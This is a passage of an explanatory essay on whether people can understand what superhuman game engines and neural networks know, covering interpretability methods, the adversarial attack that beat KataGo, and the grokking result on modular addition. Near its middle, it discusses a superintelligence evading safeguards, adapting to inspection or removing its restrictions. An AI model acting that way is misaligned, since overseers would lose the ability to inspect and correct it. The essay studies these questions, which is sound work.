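# Whether humans can understand knowledge that exceeds human knowledge, and the argument from computational transparency

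## The question and the argument, step by step

Some computer programs contain knowledge that no person has, and researchers disagree about whether people could understand it. Sceptics hold that a mind can't grasp what a far more capable mind knows. Others reply that a program differs from a human genius because people can record every step of its computation, change any step, and run it again. This is the argument from computational transparency, and chess is the simplest case to test it on.

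Stockfish is a free, open-source chess program. Its developers say that version 18 is stronger than any human even on old hardware, and that it can search over 500 million positions a second on the best machines. To choose a move, the program searches possible continuations from the current position, scores the resulting positions with a neural network, and picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides play as well as they can.

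Anyone can download Stockfish's code and make it print each position it examines, with the score. One second at full speed would produce 500 million lines, which would take almost sixteen years to read at one line a second without sleep. Would someone who read them all have Stockfish's knowledge of chess? In a 2019 game against Magnus Carlsen, Viswanathan Anand pushed a pawn to d4, where Stockfish rates c4 higher. The printout would contain every number behind that rating. But *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) points out that an engine's evaluation only shows a player which move the engine rates highest. The evaluation leaves out the chess ideas behind the choice.

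This debate uses "know" in a minimal sense. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, counts as knowledge any information that helps to solve a task, so we don't first have to settle whether a chess program has a mind. The paper lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, a new way of reasoning over what people already know, and knowledge that people don't have. It calls only the last two superhuman knowledge. Some of Stockfish's strength may come from speed alone, and to that extent the printout would contain a lot of arithmetic but few ideas.

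### Four things "understanding" can mean

A person might want to predict the program's moves. This is trivial with a copy of the program, since running the copy gives the answer, but close to hopeless without one, because anyone who could work out Stockfish's moves unaided could play as well as Stockfish. The result of the game is much easier to predict than the moves. Writers on AI use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this combination of not knowing what moves a smarter agent will make and being confident about where they will lead.

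Checking an answer is different from understanding it. If a chess program reports a forced checkmate in four moves, a patient amateur can verify it by trying every defence. There is no such procedure for checking the program's evaluation that White is better by the value of one pawn, and most people will accept it on trust. Mathematics has the clearest examples of checking, because a computer can verify each step of a formal proof (one written in a language such as Lean) whether or not anybody understands the idea.

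Explaining how the program reaches its answers is a separate task from explaining why the answers are good, though the two are easily confused. Press and Golubev built a method, BinProp, that explains why a chess move is good. A language model proposes yes-or-no properties of a position, and the method keeps those that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones. For instance, "The player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the winning positions they used and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp then explains a move by listing properties that tend to hold after it and not after the alternative. Such an explanation can be true, and useful to a player, without describing anything that happens inside Stockfish. Press and Golubev say that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

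Last, a person might learn to use the knowledge, and find moves of that kind at the board without a computer. This doesn't require knowing how the program works. Chess masters noticed from AlphaZero's games alone that it often advances its rook's pawn to h6, where the pawn restricts the enemy king. A player can adopt that habit while knowing nothing about neural networks. Conversely, a programmer who has read Stockfish's search code can explain the search completely and still lose to a decent club player.

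The argument from computational transparency is about explaining and learning. It doesn't imply that anyone will predict a superhuman system move by move, and a person can check an answer without relying on the argument.

### What there is to see inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. In the simplest design each layer takes in a list of numbers $a$ and produces a new list

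$$a' = f(Wa + b),$$

where $W$ is a table of numbers, $b$ is another list, and $f$ is some simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers in $W$ and $b$ are the weights, or parameters. Training fixes them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the input. The lists $a$ and $a'$ are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, is a convenient example. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of its network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. The layers are more complicated than the formula above, but the network has the same division into weights and activations, with a separate list of activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

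No programmer chose those weights. Training starts with a network that plays badly and repeatedly adjusts the numbers towards better answers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrows his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". He is writing about systems that generate text, but the phrase fits Leela too. As a result, although people can see all of the numbers, "We just don't know what any of it means," as Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin.

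Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour through the causal workings of its weights and activations. Its basic unit is the feature, a pattern in the activations that stands for some property of the input or the task. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,192 features from a network that predicts the moves of human players. Many respond to familiar tactics such as forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and respond most strongly on the squares involved. *Chessformer* describes these results as preliminary. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. Amodei gives the example of a language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

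In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, splits the problem of showing that a pattern stands for something into two parts: what information a network contains and what information it uses. To test what it contains, researchers train a probe, a much simpler program, to read a fact from the network's activations. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might work out the fact itself. To test what the network uses, researchers do activation patching, in which they overwrite some activations with those from a different run, let the calculation continue, and see whether the output changes.

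Jenner and colleagues did both, on chess puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. In one, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black must take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network is given only the starting position and has to choose the first move. The researchers slightly changed the position in a way that strongly affected which move was best, ran the network on both versions, and copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. Replacing the activations for h4 in the middle layers badly impaired the network's choice of move, although no piece would land on h4 until White's second move.

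The same thing happened across the whole set of puzzles. At the tenth layer, patching the square of that later move cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest reduction from any of the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55. A simple probe could also predict White's second move with 92% accuracy, at least in positions where the network had settled on a single best line.

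So the network represents a future move and uses it. How often it does this is less clear, because the 22,500 puzzles were ones this network solved and a weaker version failed. A follow-up, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), reports that the network's learned preferences among moves can override the look-ahead.

### The argument in four steps

With this vocabulary the argument goes as follows.

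1. Access: people can read every weight and activation of a model, alter any of them, and rerun the computation.
2. Recovery: people can find, in that record, an algorithm that the model follows and that is much shorter than the record.
3. Translation: people can express the variables of that algorithm in concepts they have or could form.
4. Learning: a person can acquire those concepts in the time available.

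Therefore people can understand what the model knows.

The premises form a chain, and a piece of knowledge that drops out at any step doesn't reach the conclusion.

Access is the premise that sets artificial networks apart from brains. Bau remarks that a neuroscientist may need five years to look at a handful of neurons in a mouse, while a computer scientist can look at billions of neural signals in minutes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and intervene at any point in the network. This access requires the model's weights, so a company that keeps its model closed withholds it from everyone else.

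Recovery requires a description shorter than the printout. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. For example, someone who has the equation of an ideal pendulum and its starting state can reproduce its whole motion without a list of positions. Shortness isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. They also want the short algorithm to have explanatory faithfulness, which means that its intermediate results $s_i$ closely match the network's actual activations $x_i$ at each layer $i$, over some stated range of inputs. This goes beyond behavioural faithfulness, which only requires the algorithm to give the same answers as the network. BinProp's chess motifs were not intended to be explanatorily faithful.

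One can fully accept access and still doubt recovery. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that people plainly understand those lines. People also have a complete description of the trained network, yet they find it hard to produce anything that deserves to be called understanding.

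The translation step is about vocabulary. Schut and colleagues represent what a machine knows as a set $M$ and what humans know as a set $H$. Existing human words may not fit $M - H$, the things only the machine knows. The premise says "or could form" because people can gain new concepts, such as the electric field, which nobody in 1600 had a concept of. An alien concept here would be a distinction the model uses that no one can ever put into terms a human can grasp. Hill, in *Bigger than a Blackbox*, rejects the argument at about this step. She calls deep learning a "white box" and doesn't dispute access, but she says that people can't force its results into their familiar concepts.

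The fourth premise is about actual people, who have limited time. How much time they have depends on their purpose. A chess professional can spend a year on one idea, but a doctor with a patient waiting can't. Schut and colleagues hypothesize a version of this premise, that $M - H$ isn't empty and that humans can learn some of what is in it. Roman Yampolskiy, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), takes the opposite view. He grants that people with infinite time might follow any explanation a superintelligent system produced, but argues that in practice real people won't be able to understand some explanations.

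The four-step argument is a reconstruction of reasoning spread across these authors' work. Its name comes from *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (2025), which advised the US government on its AI Action Plan. In it, Bau, McGrath and colleagues use "computational transparency" to mean the access described in the first premise, which they wanted American companies to provide. They were answering Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had said that beside superhuman AI "we'll be the three-year-olds". They replied that nobody can outwit a smarter human opponent, but anybody with the right tools can open up an AI system and inspect its calculations.

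From there they draw the much stronger conclusion that "with the right tools, no cognitive mystery is beyond reach." The four-step argument supports a claim about a particular model, to the extent that all four premises hold for it. The stronger claim covers every model and, read at its widest, anything that any mind could know. It requires recovery, translation and learning to succeed without exception, and some replacement for access when nobody can open the mind in question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the more guarded conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise to new cases. They present this conjecture as necessary for mechanistic interpretability.

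Philosophers were debating the broadest version of the question before any of this work on networks. David Deutsch holds that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. Colin McGinn holds that the constitution of the human mind puts certain truths beyond its reach, a limit he calls cognitive closure. The fourth premise adds a deadline, which is not part of either position, so a person could agree with Deutsch about what humans can understand in principle and still expect them to run out of time.

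## Outwitting a smarter opponent and inspecting how it works

Bau, McGrath and colleagues, in their reply to Hinton, gave up on outwitting a smarter system and put their hopes in inspecting how it works. The two approaches are harder to separate than they suggest. Researchers achieved some of the best-documented defeats of a superhuman game program because they had a copy of it to experiment on.

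### Why a weaker player can't predict a stronger one

The case against outwitting a smarter opponent is the same one that applied to Stockfish. Anyone who could work out Stockfish's moves unaided could play as well as it does. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment that Eliezer Yudkowsky largely wrote, makes the same argument about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

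This argument shows only that a club player must fail to predict enough of Deep Blue's moves to account for the difference in strength. The player can still predict many of them, such as the obvious recapture of a piece. The argument also applies only to games too complex for people to play perfectly. Someone who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can't lose to any machine, so superhuman play doesn't exist there.

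Vingean uncertainty involves two beliefs, one about the moves and one about the result, and Yudkowsky has a thought experiment that pulls them apart. Suppose someone playing Deep Blue writes down a probability $p(m)$ for each legal move $m$ that it might make next. Now imagine another program, RandomBlue, that picks its move by lottery with exactly those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs:

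$$P(\text{Deep Blue plays } m) = P(\text{RandomBlue plays } m) = p(m).$$

Yet the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. When RandomBlue plays a move with a low $p(m)$, it is probably a blunder. Deep Blue plays $m$ only when its estimate of the move's value, $EU[m]$, is higher than $EU[y]$ for every other move $y$, so a surprising move from Deep Blue is a sign that the player is in more trouble than they thought.

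Go professionals reason this way about their programs. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a match report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, when a Go program starts a fight or leaves a group of stones undefended before it is safe, the human opponent can be almost certain that the program has a reply ready.

Yudkowsky's broader term is cognitive uncontainability. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* applies it to any system whose options people can't effectively imagine or search, so that the system can do things nobody thought of. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program could be less competent than people overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches a part of the space of options that people find hard to handle.

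Strong uncontainability is a more serious problem for the argument from computational transparency. In this case, the system uses facts that people don't have, and they wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is an eleventh-century person who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't make sense to them because they don't know the facts that explain why it cools anything.

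The example assumes that nobody runs the air conditioner or explains how it works. If the household had a working machine and electricity, they could switch it on, feel the cold air, squeeze a pipe shut and find out which parts matter. They would still have to learn how the pressure of a fluid relates to its temperature, which a teacher could probably teach them in a few weeks but which might take them generations to work out alone. So strong uncontainability doesn't show that people can't form the necessary concepts. The example does show that access can be complete when translation has hardly begun, and that the fourth premise, about learning in the time available, depends heavily on whether there is anyone to teach.

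### What a copy of the opponent is worth

Kasparov had to play Deep Blue across a board with a clock running. By contrast, someone who has a program's weights can stop the calculation halfway, make a thousand copies of the program, run the same position again with one piece moved, or overwrite an activation. They can spend a month studying a move that took the program a second. They also don't need to find a better move themselves, just as the researchers who found Leela's look-ahead didn't have to be stronger players than Leela.

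The ban on prediction in Vinge's principle fails, at least if taken literally. Arbital's entry only says that people lose the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". A reader objects under the entry that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get every move right, given an unfeasible amount of time. That is correct, but such a prediction can be worth little, because the person would be relying only on access to the program and would have no idea why the move was good.

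The argument does hold for decisions that people make before a program meets its opponents. Running a copy of the program shows its move in any position they choose to test. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of possible states in Go at about $10^{172}$, so nobody can test them all, and whoever approves a Go program does so without knowing most of the moves it will make. Arbital reaches the same conclusion about agents that build other agents, which have to approve a successor's design on more abstract grounds than a list of its actions.

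An expert can also explain a move afterwards without having been able to predict it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay that uses chess programs as a preview of smarter systems, observes that experts can follow most of AlphaZero's moves. Many of the rare baffling ones become clear once the expert plays out a few continuations. According to the essay, the expert can name the pros and cons that make the move a leading candidate, but may not be able to say why AlphaZero preferred it to the alternative.

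I would call that a weak kind of explanation, except that strong players are very good at finding something to like in a move once they know AlphaZero chose it.

Such explanations are easy to come up with in hindsight. When Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, they guarded against this by testing the players on new positions.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. For each position, its neural network gives a probability for every next move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program evaluates before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already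 much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

The researchers set out to train another program to beat KataGo. They allowed themselves to run KataGo's network on any position but not to look at its weights, which stayed fixed throughout. Their attacking program had the same general design as KataGo and started from random weights. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When the attacker's search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it ran KataGo's network to see what KataGo would play. This gets round Vinge's principle directly, since a weak player with a copy of a strong one can run the copy instead of guessing its moves. A beginner that loses every game has little to learn from, so the researchers started the attacker against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions and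 deeper search as it improved.

The attacker first won through a trick with the rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search, and its training took only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while a move could still change the outcome, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played with this trick.

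A new attacker, trained against the repaired version, leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

The method also worked on the original KataGo, which didn't have the rule about passing. The attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo didn't search, and 97.3% when it used 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The attacker won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move, and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

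The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker is still not a good Go player. The project's *Human games* page records that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat the attacker by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, then studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the plan with no computer help during play. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* gives the score in one set of games as 14 wins out of 15.

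KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals studied with it. Even so, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before a program found them by trial and error.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the attack with extra training. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's practice games started from positions in which a player was building the ring trap. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network trained this way, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. But after the researchers trained the attacker further against the new network, the attacker won 47% of games with KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

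Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one of the two, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other in nine alternating rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program using a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

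| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on known attacks, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training on known attacks, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds, attacker trained from an early checkpoint | 512 | 81% |
| Nine alternating rounds, same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine alternating rounds, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
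| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence was nearly useless once the defender searched eight times as much, although a different attacker could still beat it. The 91% figure comes from a new trick without any ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. Most of the other reliable attacks are variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, and can explain to a novice how to avoid them all. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, but none of their defences held against an attacker that could keep learning.

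### A flaw found, or a system understood

Pelrine clearly learned more than a memorised sequence of moves. People who had grasped the plan could adapt it to a new opponent much better than the program that had discovered it. Without retraining, the original ring attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People using the plan beat both, along with several other programs.

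But they learned about a gap in KataGo's knowledge. An amateur can see that a ring of stones is in danger, while KataGo's network often misjudges it. In the notation of Schut and colleagues, this knowledge belongs to $H - M$, the things that humans know and the machine doesn't. The argument from computational transparency is about $M - H$, the things that only the machine knows. Beating KataGo with a ring doesn't help someone understand why it prefers a particular opening move.

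The attack also explains little about how KataGo works. The researchers found it before they could explain why it worked, and the explanation they offer is thin. They compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differ by a single stone, which decides whether the ring is closed. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels, or groups of activations, at layer 26. Training against the attack changed the same channels. This narrows down where the problem is but doesn't show what those channels compute.

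Wu's more specific idea was that a convolutional network might learn to judge whether a group of stones is safe by a local procedure that breaks down when the group is large. The vision transformer was a test of whether the convolutional design was to blame. It was also vulnerable to the ring, so the design can't fully explain the failure. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself. Both networks may still have learned a similar bad procedure for different reasons. Finding out would require recovering the procedure from the weights, which is the subject of the argument's second premise.

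The history of the defences also suggests that researchers lack this understanding. Someone who knew how the network judges rings could presumably predict which variants would still work, but researchers found them by training more attackers. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, computer scientist Huan Zhang says the main lesson is that "we do not fully understand the AI systems we build today."

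The KataGo case is good evidence that people can beat a system far stronger than themselves if they have a fixed copy of it. Doing so required only limited access, without the weights. The case provides almost no evidence for recovery or translation.

It also shows how the confident half of Vingean uncertainty can be wrong. Before 2022 any observer would have bet on KataGo against an amateur who gave it nine stones. That confidence came from KataGo's games against opponents who were trying to play good Go, and it didn't carry over to an opponent who was trying to build a ring. The professionals' inference that the program has a reply prepared when it leaves a group undefended also fails against such an opponent. Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

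### Starting a queen ahead

A more traditional way to beat a stronger player is to start with an advantage. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报, and had five hours of thinking time. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns.

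Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move. In the second, Shin chose an opening with a long known sequence that fills much of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won that game by four and a half points and the third by eleven and a half. Arbital had suggested that a superhuman Go player might beat the best human even at two stones, but KataGo didn't manage it on these terms. Shin's plan didn't depend on examining the program's internal workings.

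Safeguards on AI might work like Shin's two stones. In 2025 Neel Nanda argued that neither interpretability nor testing a model from the outside was likely to give highly reliable protection against a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. He thought it exceptionally hard to reason about how such a system could evade his plans, but he still wanted interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. A reader who could beat the chess engine Stockfish when it started without its queen suggested thinking of interpretability and other safeguards as extra pieces for the human side.

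Nanda answered that queen's odds work because Stockfish was developed for normal chess and copes badly with strange chess. He argued that a superintelligence would be developed in the real world, where interpretability research and safeguards exist, and could reason about obstacles that were new to it. Another reader doubted the claim about Stockfish, which relies heavily on search. Nanda conceded that he didn't know the details and had assumed that Stockfish would do worse than a program built for the handicap.

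LeelaQueenOdds is such a program, a version of Leela that its developers trained to play without a queen. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will play the best reply. When the engine is a queen down, nearly every move loses on that assumption, so it has little basis for preferring moves that people find difficult. According to a post in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, the developers instead optimise the program against a bot that simulates a human master. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, whose author almost always loses to LeelaQueenOdds, reports that "playing Leela feels like playing chess while tired".

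Training for the handicap seems to win back a good part of what the queen was worth. The essay on forecasting superintelligence estimated that losing a queen would reduce AlphaZero from about 3500 Elo to about 1500, so that a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably crush it. A participant in the exchange with Nanda reported a rating of 2000 to 2700 for LeelaQueenOdds, depending on how much time the players have. The programs differ and the estimates are rough, but the comparison supports Nanda's conclusion that a handicap counts for less against an opponent that has prepared for it, whether or not he was right about Stockfish.

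The reader was right that a large enough handicap lets a weak player beat any opponent, but as another participant pointed out, it is hard to know how large it has to be. In chess, people can find out by playing. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* counts 698,000 games at queen's odds alone, and a human who loses one has lost only a few minutes. Nobody can calibrate safeguards against a superintelligence through repeated losses like these. The rules of chess also prevent Stockfish from putting its queen back on the board, whereas a system that acts in the wider world may have ways to remove the restrictions on it.

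Unlike an extra queen, which helps a chess player who understands nothing about the opponent, a view of the opponent's calculations helps only as far as people can read it. Their tools for reading large models are still incomplete. The people who beat KataGo were also studying a network that did not change while they worked. If a system adapts to inspection, inspecting it becomes another contest with a smarter opponent, and Vinge's principle applies to the inspector too.

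## From complete access to an algorithm in small systems

Researchers could stop KataGo at any layer and still couldn't say how it judges a ring of stones. The network may have been too large for them, or a full record of a computation may not lead people to the algorithm even when the system is small. A 1970s computer chip and some networks that learned a single piece of arithmetic help tell these possibilities apart.

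### The level that access supplies

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. For example, a machine might add hours on a clock face, so that 9 o'clock plus 5 hours gives 2 o'clock. The computational level covers the problem the machine solves, which is addition with every full 12 removed. The algorithmic level covers the steps the machine follows and how it represents the numbers. It might add 9 and 5 and then subtract 12, look up the answer in a table of 144 entries, or turn a pointer. The implementation level covers the gears or transistors that carry out those steps.

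Complete access to a network gives researchers its implementation level, where it consists of multiplications by known weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers know essentially all there is to know formally about a network at this level. For a simple task they also know the computational level, because they chose the task. The recovery premise is about the algorithm in between, which neither of the other levels determines. For example, all three clock machines give the same answers, so the answers don't show which algorithm a machine uses.

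Philosophers of science had already encountered this gap in computer simulations. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds this definition too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. The two definitions can classify a small system differently. If someone knows the state of every part of a small chip but has no idea why the chip does what it does, the chip is opaque by Beisbart's definition but may not be by Humphreys's, depending on which elements count as relevant.

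Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022) divides transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on particular hardware and data. Anyone with a network's weights can get nearly perfect run transparency by logging every activation. The other two kinds are harder to get for a trained network than for ordinary software, because nobody wrote the network's algorithm down and people can't match weights to the steps of an algorithm they haven't found.

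### Neuroscience on a games chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of brain research on a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier project, Visual6502, had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the transistors and wires accurately enough for a simulated copy to run real games. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulation while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, treating the transistors as neurons and the games as behaviours. They had the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

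Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, they also knew what a good answer would look like. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the parts that carry it out, and then reads the next instruction. An instruction might, for example, have the arithmetic unit add the contents of two registers, which are small internal stores. The arithmetic unit is made of one-bit adders, the adders are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

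One standard method is the lesion study, in which researchers damage a part and see which abilities disappear. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for exactly one. The transistors that only one game needed aren't specialised for that game, so it would be a mistake to infer that any of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor". They belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which the games happen to use differently while starting up.

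The other methods produced results of the same sort.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several distinct types | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing single transistors with the picture | Some strongly track the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct connection with that brightness |
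| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that differ by region, much as in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Registers affect the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | The influence runs both ways |
| Summarising all activity in six signals | Some signals match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

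Several of these findings are true, and a neuroscientist who obtained them from a brain could publish them, but none leads to the cycle of reading, decoding and executing. Similarly, in an earlier parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display but still doesn't know how a computer works.

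This failure rules out the version of the argument from computational transparency in which enough data yields the algorithm by itself. But the methods were at fault, since a short description of the chip certainly existed. A small team of people had designed it. Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking."

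Jonas and Kording also limited how they used their access, to stay close to what is possible with animals. They ran only the games, and only during startup. Someone free to write programs for the chip could make it add the same two numbers repeatedly and see which transistors respond. Jonas and Kording say that control over the running code would have helped, as would theory, since people who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They also wanted methods that search for structure at several levels at once.

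This defence has a limit for neural networks. Nobody designed the algorithm inside a trained network, so there may be no short description of it for better methods to find.

### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found such a description in a network trained to do addition modulo 113, which is clock arithmetic with 113 hours. The network was a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, but with only one layer and, going by its published dimensions, about 226,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible questions and tested it on the rest.

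The network quickly memorised the training questions but still failed the unseen ones. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%, a delayed success that researchers call grokking. By then the network must have been doing something more general than remembering answers, but it was not yet clear what.

It places the numbers around a circle. Write $P$ for the modulus, and let $w = 2\pi k/P$ for some whole number $k$, the frequency. The number $a$ then sits at the angle $wa$. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn around the circle drops out just as a full 113 does. The network never handles the angles themselves, only their sines and cosines, which it combines by the identities taught in school trigonometry:

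$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns, so the highest score goes to the $c$ that equals the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $P$.

A modulus of 7 is small enough to do by hand. Let the inputs be 3 and 5, with $k = 1$. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. The number 3 has cosine $-0.901$ and sine $0.434$, and the number 5 has cosine $-0.223$ and sine $-0.975$. The identities give

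$$\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi \cdot 8}{7}\right) = (-0.901)(-0.223) - (0.434)(-0.975) \approx 0.62,$$
$$\sin\left(\tfrac{2\pi \cdot 8}{7}\right) = (0.434)(-0.223) + (-0.901)(-0.975) \approx 0.78.$$

These are the cosine and sine of the number 1, so the two inputs have landed in the right place on the circle. The scores $\cos(2\pi(8-c)/7)$ for the seven possible answers are:

| $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
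|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The answer 1 scores highest, but its neighbours score fairly close to it. With 113 numbers on the circle, they would be much closer, at 0.998. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from several frequencies. All the waves peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. In the example with 7 numbers, adding a second wave with $k = 2$ raises the score of the right answer to 2, while no wrong answer scores more than 0.40.

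### The evidence that the network works this way

Any correct method of addition gives the same answers, so Nanda and colleagues had to look inside the network to find out which method it used. The table that turns input numbers into activations could have mixed all 56 available frequencies, but only six had appreciable strength. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

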